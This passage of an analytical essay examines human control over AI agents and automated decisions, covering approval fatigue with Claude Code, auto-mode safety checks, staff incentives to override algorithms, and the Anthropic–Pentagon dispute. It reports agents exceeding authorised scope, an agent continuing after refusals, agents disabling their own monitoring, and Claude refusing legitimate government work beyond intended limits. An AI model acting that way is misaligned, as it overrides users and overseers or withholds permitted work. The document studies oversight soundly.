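Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the trial's because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

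People can do much better than 13.6% in other circumstances. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

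Yan's participants had to answer only 18 plain-language prompts, and most people can recognise a purchase they did not ask for, but a developer well into a project may be shown a long line of code. Much of the difference between 60% and 13.6% probably comes from what the prompts show and how often they appear, although the two studies measured different things.

### From approving actions to watching the agent

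People can supervise an agent without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, before auto mode existed, found that people let Claude Code run without manual approvals more often as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users with about ten sessions behind them. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic interprets the difference as a change of strategy, from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

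Salerno and colleagues' survey supports part of this interpretation. In it, 69% of practitioners said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary, and 52% checked its work at the end. But 40% said they sometimes let it run with little active monitoring, and one interviewee described this as crossing his fingers.

The rise in interruptions, to 9% of turns, is also modest. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, from the technology news site The Decoder, summarises it as experienced users giving agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that newer users approve more partly because of how the product was set up.

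Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. A higher interruption rate shows that people are present and paying some attention, but not that they would notice a dangerous command in time.

Anthropic uses these findings to argue against laws requiring a person to approve every action, which it says would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks the important thing is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic would benefit from lighter rules, but the trial later supported its doubts about approving every action.

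A person who watches an agent may step in too late to undo an action, whereas a person who approves actions can stop them beforehand. In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the benefits office's agent would still take about 12 irreversible actions while working through its 300 letters. In practice, it would take far more, because it sends a confirmation for each letter.

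The agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. A person who relies on these questions depends on the agent to recognise where its permission ends.

### What exactly did the person authorise?

Someone at Anthropic asked Claude Code to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude Code tried to use a role with full administrative control over the company's cloud account. That role included access to billing information, but it also allowed far more than the person had requested. Anthropic says auto mode detected the mismatch.

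Whether a person would have authorised this depends on what they gave permission for. Permission for an action covers one command. If the user had approved a command that named the administrator role, they would formally have authorised full control, even without knowing what the role allowed. They would have had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power without epistemic access.

A user who approves a plan authorises its steps only in as much detail as the plan gives. If the plan is to "give the finance team a suitable role" rather than to "give the finance team the read-only billing role", the agent chooses the role. In Claude Code, accepting a plan can also change how the user supervises the work. Anthropic's documentation lists one option that accepts the plan and switches to auto mode, and another that accepts it and keeps manual approval of each edit. A user who chooses auto mode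 may never see which role the agent picks.

A user who approves a goal approves the result and leaves the agent to work out how to achieve it. The request for billing access set a goal, but the words "read-only" limited it and ruled out the administrator role. If the user had asked only for "access to the bills", the objection to that role would have depended on how a sensible person would understand the request.

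Permission for a class of actions is a standing rule. A developer tired of approval prompts might have allowed every command that manages the cloud account. This rule would have covered the administrator role, which the developer never thought of and did not want for this task. The agent would then have gone beyond the request without breaking the rule.

Salerno and colleagues also found examples of agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than their users wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too.

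The scope of a refusal can be just as unclear. Another interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee could not tell whether it was respecting the refusals or getting round them. Refusing a request to read a passwords file could rule out only that file, leaving the agent free to look for the password elsewhere, or it could rule out anything that requires the password. An approve-or-refuse prompt does not let the user say which they mean.

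Agents also have to interpret vague instructions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about which action the user wants from uncertainty about what that action should apply to. Both have caused problems. In examples adapted from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and it tried to delete copies on a shared server when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. OpenAI has also reported cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as wider permission, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

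People do not always agree about the scope of an instruction either. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people independently judged whether 106 proposed actions in simulated office tasks were authorised. They answered "unsure" in 24% of their ratings, and 28 of the actions had no clear majority either way. The person who gave the instruction presumably knows better than these outsiders, but may not have thought about the question until the agent raised it.

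Some designs try to work out what a user wants from their past approvals. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that treats a simulated user's 95% approval rate as a sign that the user wants fewer check-ins. The system then drops one of its checks for low-risk plans, but not for security-sensitive ones. By that standard, the average Claude Code user, with an approval rate of 97%, would also qualify for fewer check-ins. Salerno and colleagues object that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that learned from them could treat a user's inattention as permission.

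### When an automated check gives permission

If people cannot usefully approve every action, they can set rules and leave an automated check to apply them. In Anthropic's description of auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those within the project without review. A model checks riskier actions against more than 20 rules about what to block, a list of exceptions, and the user's messages. It does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. When the check blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

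Arguably, the user still authorises what this check lets through. People often give permission in advance for actions they will not witness, as the shop in the ICO's example does when it decides which payment cards to take. The user can add rules, turn auto mode off, or require a prompt for particular commands. The check also starts from the user's words and treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This is a stricter reading of the user's permission than many users apply themselves after dozens of approval prompts.

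The trial strengthens this case. Testers who approved the dangerous command had personally authorised it, but their approval protected nobody. If authorisation is meant to stop an agent from doing what its user would forbid, an automated check that blocks 89% of dangerous commands does this better than a person who blocks 13.6%.

The argument against this is that the check does more than apply rules. The shop's machine can identify a customer's card without judgement, but auto mode has to judge whether a request to tidy up some code also permits the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, contrasts this with traditional controls such as file permissions, which either grant access or refuse it. Under the ICO's standard for decisions about people, such a system's judgements would not count as human just because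 a person designed it.

The check can also be wrong about what the user agreed to. In a test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check flagged the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as covering the action. It would be odd to say that the user authorised those actions, since the check's mistake was to count them as authorised.

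The rules may also be only partly the user's own. Anthropic writes the standard ones, and many users get auto mode because it is the default. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision by its developer. A user who has never opened the settings has accepted that decision, perhaps without knowing what it was.

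People may not want to set firm rules even when they can. In Yan's experiment, one group of 35 participants set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Only 10 participants chose "never" for reading private information, although it would have blocked two actions that went beyond the task and none that the assistant needed to take.

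The group with these rules blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for the group that approved every action. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. Yan added some participants to this group later, but the result was similar among those originally assigned at random. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how many of these actions went ahead.

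A third group in the experiment had an automated reviewer, which referred all seven of these actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, because a person who never asked for travel insurance can decide on the spot that $12 is a good price, and the approval then extends the original permission. One cannot tell from a record of clicks whether a person made such a decision or was not paying attention.

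It seems most accurate to say that a user of auto mode authorises the arrangement, while the check decides individual cases. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user keeps formal authority, but much of the real authority passes to the check. The user's authority is more than nominal if they know roughly what the check blocks, can see what it let through, and can change the rules when they disagree. Baum and Laux set a similar condition for the emergency brake. A user who meets none of these conditions has authorised the agent's actions only in the sense that they left auto mode on.

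Fixed limits are easier to defend as the user's own. A rule that forbids a command blocks it in every mode, without judgement about what the user meant. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. If the agent in the billing case had been unable to grant administrator roles, preventing the mistake would not have depended on a tired developer or a fallible check.

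Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users can set a rule that forces a prompt for those commands and leaves the rest to the check. They would then see a handful of requests a day, all important, and might examine them as critically as they do plans. The trial did not test this arrangement, because its testers saw the dangerous command among many routine ones.

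## Whether staff are free to overrule the system

The third premise of the argument for human control is that overseers are free and willing to refuse. It fails whenever someone sees that a decision is wrong and approves it anyway. While a developer who refuses a command on their own computer usually answers to nobody, an employee who refuses an AI system's recommendation may have to explain this to a manager, and may be blamed if the system turns out to have been right.

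### How blame changes the decision to override

Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office suspects that the system has got a claim wrong. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the reviewer should override the system whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. But the reviewer also has a job to protect. Let:

- q be the probability, in the reviewer's judgement, that the system is wrong.
- L be the personal cost of signing a decision that later proves wrong.
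- K be the personal cost of an override that later proves wrong.
- c be the cost of making any override, such as the time it takes to write a justification.

A reviewer who thinks only of these costs will override the system when qL is greater than (1−q)K + c, which means

q > (K + c)/(K + L)

If K and L are equal and overriding adds no burden (c is 0), the reviewer needs to be just over 50% sure that the system is wrong. If managers blame staff three times as much for a mistaken override as for signing the system's mistake (K is 3 and L is 1), and c is 0.5, the reviewer needs to be 87.5% sure. If managers never blame anyone for signing, L is 0 and the reviewer will not override the system even when certain it is wrong.

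Fear of blame could remove most of the benefit of oversight. Suppose again that reviewers' suspicions follow two bell curves, and that they catch 60% of wrong decisions when they overturn 10% of right ones. If they overrode the system whenever they were more than 50% sure it was wrong, they would correct about 12 of the day's 100 wrong decisions and overturn about seven right ones. If they waited until they were 87.5% sure, they would correct fewer than one. Reviewers who were twice as good at telling wrong decisions from right ones would correct about 72 at the 50% threshold and 48 at the 87.5% threshold, so training would help, but fear of blame would still remove much of the benefit.

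In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of how AI changes what workers need, people whose work an AI system helped to manage said they needed to give little explanation for following its recommendations but had to justify departing from them. One said that once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." The EDPS also warns that fear of the consequences if a system's recommendation later proves correct may stop staff from overriding it.

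Staff can feel this pressure without a particular manager applying it. Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, propose that people also conform to algorithms because their workplace treats the algorithm as legitimate, much as people go along with a group. Unlike automation bias, this conformity does not require people to believe the algorithm is right. The recruiters and lenders the Joint Research Centre interviewed were similarly reluctant to challenge their employers' guidelines.

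### Managers who penalise good overrides

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam tested in a laboratory whether managers penalise people for not following an AI's advice. Participants acting as decision-makers received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Other participants, acting as managers, then decided what bonus to pay them. The researchers varied whether managers could see all of the recommendations, one of them or none.

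Managers paid lower bonuses to people who went against the AI's advice, even when those people had made a better decision, according to a press release on ResponseSource. Decision-makers then followed the AI even when they had reason to know better, and their decisions got worse. *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, a blog post about the research, adds that penalties were especially likely when an override ended badly. In the terms used above, a lower bonus for a good override raises c, and a further penalty for a bad one raises K.

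The press release gives no figures for the size of the penalties, so the experiment is better evidence that such penalties occur than of how much they matter. The managers in the experiment also had no long working relationship with the people they paid. A real manager who has seen a reviewer make good decisions for years might trust an unexplained override, although real managers can also do far more damage to a reviewer's career.

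If the AI is usually right and a manager cannot see what the employee knew, the manager may understandably see an override as a probable mistake. If the override turns out well, the manager may attribute that to luck. The researchers recommend giving managers better ways to evaluate the reasons for an override, and rewarding the quality of a decision instead of only its outcome.

Managers may also value AI advice as protection for themselves. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch's *Managerial advice-taking* found that managers take advice from people and algorithms more to share responsibility than to make accurate decisions. A manager who thinks this way has a reason to dislike even correct overrides. If something goes wrong after an employee overrules the system, the manager has to defend the employee instead of being able to blame the system.

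### When staff override the system to look good

Some workplaces instead discourage staff from following the AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with AI recommendations. The workers hoped for a contract extension, which depended on feedback from a human resources evaluator. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed it less and did the job worse.

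*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation of why workers might override an algorithm that has better information than they do. If only highly skilled workers know enough to improve on the algorithm, overriding it is a sign of skill, so less skilled workers have a reason to override it too. This incentive grows when the algorithm is less certain, because skilled workers then disagree with it more often, which makes a less skilled worker's override more believable. The paper cites earlier evidence that patients think less of doctors who use computerised recommendations.

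These results are compatible with those of Kremer and his colleagues. The workers in Almog's experiment wanted to show that they were good at a task, while the decision-makers in Kremer's wanted a bonus from managers who preferred them to follow the AI. In both experiments, people moved away from the most accurate choice towards the one they expected an observer to reward. A benefits office could therefore have too few overrides under one manager and too many under another, even with the same system and equally skilled reviewers.

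### Workload and the Cigna doctors

An employer can also discourage overrides by leaving no time for them. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the US news organisation ProPublica, described how the health insurer Cigna handled some claims for tests and procedures. Cigna's software, PxDx, checked whether the company accepted the procedure for the diagnosis on the claim. If not, the software sent the claim to a company doctor, who signed the denial. PxDx was a matching algorithm and, unlike most modern AI, did not learn from data.

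ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the benefits office's 54 seconds a case, the same denials would have taken 4,500 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

Cigna replied that the software verified the codes on common, low-cost procedures to pay doctors faster, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay after treatment may still receive the bill, however. The reply is relevant to how much harm the process did, but it does not suggest that the reviewing doctors were looking for mistakes.

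Despite the quick reviews, most of the denials may have followed from Cigna's policy, if its list of accepted procedures was sound and the treating doctors had entered the right codes. But a company doctor who signs 50 denials at once cannot notice the patient whose unusual history justified the test. ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, which would leave most mistakes undiscovered.

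Time pressure can discourage staff from overruling the system even if no manager threatens them. A Cigna doctor who read one file for five minutes would have spent as long on it as colleagues spent on 250 denials. In the benefits office, five minutes on one claim uses up the time for more than five others. Careful reviewers look slow when managers also set targets for volume, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

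### Discretion that staff rarely use

Advisers in Poland's public employment services had a clear right to change the group the algorithm assigned to a job seeker. They did so in 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights organisation that investigated the scheme. If advisers had corrected every mistake, the algorithm would have been right more than 99% of the time, which is hard to believe given that it relied on a short computer-based interview.

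Panoptykon mentions several possible reasons for the low override rate, including lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. Only the fear of supervisors clearly means that staff were not free to overrule the system, because an adviser who trusts the computer is free to disagree with it but sees no reason to. In offices where managers discouraged or banned overrides, the rate partly measured whether staff obeyed their managers and was weak evidence of what they thought of the algorithm.

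Police officers in Durham faced a different kind of pressure when they used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which classed suspects as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. The EDPS cites observers who found that HART's scores guided decisions on whether to charge a suspect or offer a place on Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme. In a 2018 article, Marion Oswald and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop or introduce the tool, explained that its designers had deliberately made it more likely to overestimate risk than to underestimate it.

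When a tool is cautious, officers need to be willing to overrule it in favour of leniency, but that is when they have most to lose. If an officer sends a suspect whom HART rated high-risk to a rehabilitation programme and the suspect then attacks someone, there is a record that the officer ignored a warning. If the officer follows an exaggerated rating, the suspect loses a chance of rehabilitation, and probably nobody will find out that the rating was wrong. In the formula above, K is large and L is close to zero.

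The evidence from Durham is weaker than the evidence from Poland. Officers in Durham frequently followed the tool, but this does not show how often it was wrong when they did, or whether they were afraid to depart from it. Some may have agreed with its ratings, and finding out would require comparing their own assessments with their final decisions.

### Experts who could only advise

Reviewers had no formal right to intervene in England's exam grading in 2020. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so the regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. According to Ofqual, the model lowered 39.1% of the proposed grades for A-levels, the exams that largely decide university places. Most of these fell by one grade. The model relied heavily on each school's past results, so an exceptional student at a school with poor results could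 lose a grade because of how earlier students had done.

Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the model. According to the EDPS, when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the model, it faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Advisers without a vote can still persuade people, or warn the public if persuasion fails, but a non-disclosure agreement may prevent them from giving that warning.

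The government and Ofqual did overrule the model four days after students received their A-level results, following protests. They abandoned the adjusted grades and let students have their teachers' grades instead if these were higher. So human control existed, but it belonged to ministers and the regulator, and they used it only after the model had visibly harmed many thousands of students at once. An algorithm that wronged 20 people a day in a benefits office would be unlikely to cause similar protests.

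### Who takes the blame

People often hold the person who signs a decision responsible for it, however little that person could do about it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

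One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators made mistakes partly because the control room gave them misleading information.

The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in 2018, followed a similar pattern. Arizona prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had a chance to act but had been looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages.

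In the benefits office, each reviewer signs about 20 wrong decisions a day. If a newspaper found one, the signature would identify a reviewer who had 54 seconds to read the claim. The office could discipline that reviewer and promise more training without changing the workload or the system.

The threat of blame makes reviewers more willing to override, because it raises L, the loss from signing a mistake, but it doesn't give them more time to read each file carefully. A reviewer who fears blame and has 54 seconds can only act on weaker suspicions, which means overturning more right decisions along with the wrong ones. If the same office also punishes overrides, the reviewer cannot avoid blame.

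### How a human signature makes an algorithm more acceptable

An organisation may gain from putting a person in the loop even if that person doesn't improve its decisions. Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a Human in the Loop* reports an experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, predicted how well other people had done in a maths test. For each prediction, the students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers had selected human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

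When students had to accept the estimate as it stood, they chose the model over the human source 66% of the time. When they could adjust the estimate, this rose by seven percentage points. They also felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

The students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and their changes to the worst estimates tended to be smaller. A human check is most valuable when a system goes badly wrong, and Sele and Chugunova conclude that these students failed as an emergency brake. The students could change estimates without being punished, but this freedom did not help them because they could not tell when the algorithm was wrong. They had only short profiles to work from, and an expert with more information might do better.

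A field experiment at a large European savings bank had a more favourable result. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice that a human banker had helped to produce, and its results did not support the concern that bankers would make the AI's advice worse by overriding it. Human involvement benefited customers, but largely because it made the advice more appealing, and much less because the bankers' abilities complemented the AI's.

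Customers benefit when a banker's name persuades them to take good advice. But if staff in the benefits office are not free to withhold a signature, it can harm claimants, who may assume that a person considered the case and so not appeal against a wrong refusal.

### When it makes sense to discourage overrides

A manager could reply that discouraging overrides protects claimants, because most overrides are mistakes. There is good evidence for this in some settings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on whether to release defendants on bail. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden recommendations at random.

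The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. A court that banned overrides would prevent the majority's mistakes but lose the contribution of these judges. A court that knew who they were could treat them differently. An organisation therefore needs to know whose overrides help, not just how overrides perform on average.

It also needs to know how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly refusing a claim is much worse than wrongly paying one, reviewers can reduce harm even when most of their overrides are mistaken. A manager who only counted mistakes might therefore forbid overrides that protect claimants.

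A high success rate for overrides can mislead a manager, because pressure on staff affects which decisions they override. The reviewers who waited until they were 87.5% sure would be right in about nine in ten of their overrides, but they would let through more than 99 of the day's 100 wrong decisions. To find out whether staff are holding back, the office would have to examine the decisions they doubted but signed. If a group of those decisions were wrong more than half the time, staff should have overridden them, even if a wrong override did as much harm as a wrong approval.

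Some organisations cannot easily find out which decisions were right. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan model a person who supervises a machine in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. If a doctor overrules a machine that recommends a biopsy, there is no tissue sample to show whether the machine was right. The doctor is trying to do the best for each patient rather than to test the machine fairly, and may never learn whether the machine makes better decisions. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, points out that someone may therefore keep overriding a better machine without being prejudiced against machines.

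Bail decisions have the same problem, since a court cannot observe whether a defendant it kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. Angelova and her colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to compare the judges with the algorithm. Few benefits offices could develop such methods. They could, however, recheck a random sample of claims, because the evidence for a claim still exists after the decision.

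A ban on overrides may also prevent staff from learning. The University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024) reports that, in online tasks with 161 participants, people who could overrule an AI early on became more motivated and better able to understand complex work. They learned faster when they also received incentive pay. Overrides that seem wasteful in a reviewer's first month could help the reviewer learn to make good ones.

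The case for discouraging overrides also depends on the system continuing to work as it did when the office measured it. When an unexpected technical fault produced wrong risk scores, the child welfare workers were less likely to follow them. An office whose staff had learned never to disagree with the system would not have had this protection. If an office has good evidence that its reviewers make ordinary decisions worse, it could stop asking them to sign those decisions but still let them object when something looks badly wrong. If it required their signatures but punished them for refusing to sign, they would be responsible for decisions they are not free to change.

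## Whether a developer can limit what its customers do

A developer that forbids customers to use its AI system in some way may never learn whether they obeyed. The fourth premise of the argument for human control is that what people refuse does not happen, even when others run the system. For the company that built the benefits office's system, the premise depends on whether its ban on searching for fraud suspects affects an office that badly wants to find them.

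### Four kinds of limit

A contract term is a promise by the customer. If the customer breaks it, the developer can sue or end the contract, but only if the developer finds out. Suppose the benefits office would save £1 million by searching for fraud suspects, and would owe the developer £5 million if caught. An office that cared only about money would keep its promise if the chance of getting caught was above 20%. The chance could well be that high if the system runs on the developer's servers, where the developer may be able to look through the office's requests. If the office runs its own copy and the chance falls to 2%, the payment would have to exceed £50 million to deter it.

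Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which works even when nobody is watching. In January 2026, Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that it is neither a terms-of-service agreement nor a list of prohibited outputs.

A contract can forbid customers from using a model for a particular purpose, but the model often has to infer the purpose from the request alone. A request to summarise one person's phone records may not show whether a detective is working on a single case or an agency is working through the whole population. A request to find tanks in a photograph may not show whether a person will check the answer before anyone fires. A model trained to be cautious will therefore refuse some legitimate requests, while a more compliant one will help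 with some forbidden projects one request at a time.

A developer can restrict access to a model by choosing who may use it. Anthropic announced a model called Mythos in April 2026 and released it only to a few selected organisations, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026). Restricting access keeps out people the developer doesn't trust, but it doesn't by itself stop a selected organisation from misusing the model.

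Finally, a developer can withdraw its service from a customer or decide not to release a model. Either step stops the good uses along with the bad ones.

How effective these limits are depends on who has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. All four can be effective while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. They are weaker when a customer runs its own copy, and weaker still when the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

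| Limit | What enforces it | If a customer runs its own copy | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Courts, and the threat of losing the contract | Still binds the customer, but the developer may not see a breach | A licence may forbid some uses, but the developer doesn't know who the users are |
| Trained refusals | The model's own behaviour | Last unless the customer can retrain the model | Users with some skill can train them away |
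| Restricted access | Identity checks and control of accounts | The developer chooses who gets a copy, but not who uses it afterwards | No longer possible |
| Withdrawal | Control of the servers, or of an unreleased model | The copy may keep working, but the developer can refuse to update it | The developer can only withhold its next model |

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, was one of Anthropic's largest customers to test these limits. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American AI companies signed contracts with the department worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The department used Claude under a policy written for government customers. That September, it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According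 to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

Even with these exceptions, Anthropic permitted the Pentagon to use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a conservative news site. But after the company raised concerns about Claude's use in a sensitive operation overseas, defence officials began to question whether they could depend on Claude during operations. Press reports that Anthropic later gave the court identified the overseas operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's leader,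 Nicolás Maduro.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what happened next, based on the appeals court's opinion. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk.

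In early March, Hegseth made this designation under two laws. The Pentagon used the first, a 2018 law on the security of technology the government buys, to order Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and to bar contractors from using them in Pentagon work. The second is a military procurement law with a narrower definition of risk. Hegseth had also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the Pentagon.

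Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the main measures that month while the case continued. The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

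In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin struck down the designation under the military procurement law. That law is about an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that it did not cover a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it enough notice or opportunity to respond. She struck down the wider ban on contractors doing business with the company as well.

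Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Earlier in the case, she had written that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude and find another supplier, as AEI's *Of free speech claims and supply chain risks* notes.

On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was such manipulation, even if Anthropic did it openly and with "noble intentions". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because of the contract dispute, not its public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government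 could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions, because the law in her case was different. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep it out of contractors' work for the department, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

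Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

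### What Anthropic could enforce

The two courts reached different results partly because they considered different kinds of limit. Lin treated the two restrictions as contract terms. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article summarising her opinion, reports that Anthropic could not technically enforce them once the Pentagon had deployed Claude, and could not directly see how the Pentagon used it. If officials had secretly broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from the press or a whistleblower.

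In a court filing quoted in Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*, Anthropic said that Hegseth had first accused it of having an "operational veto" over Claude in classified systems, but later abandoned the claim. According to Anthropic, the government then worried that the company would secretly build limits into future models before delivering them, and that the Pentagon's testing might miss these limits.

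The appeals court's majority focused on this earlier stage, when Anthropic trains the model. It had some evidence that trained refusals could interfere with government use. The court record describes Claude refusing some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages about violence, according to another conservative outlet, PJ Media, in *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Anthropic developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work.

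None of those requests sounds like mass surveillance of Americans or an autonomous weapon, so Claude's training seems to have blocked some work that Anthropic was willing to allow. The contract terms covered the two uses Anthropic wanted to prevent but gave it no way to check for them.

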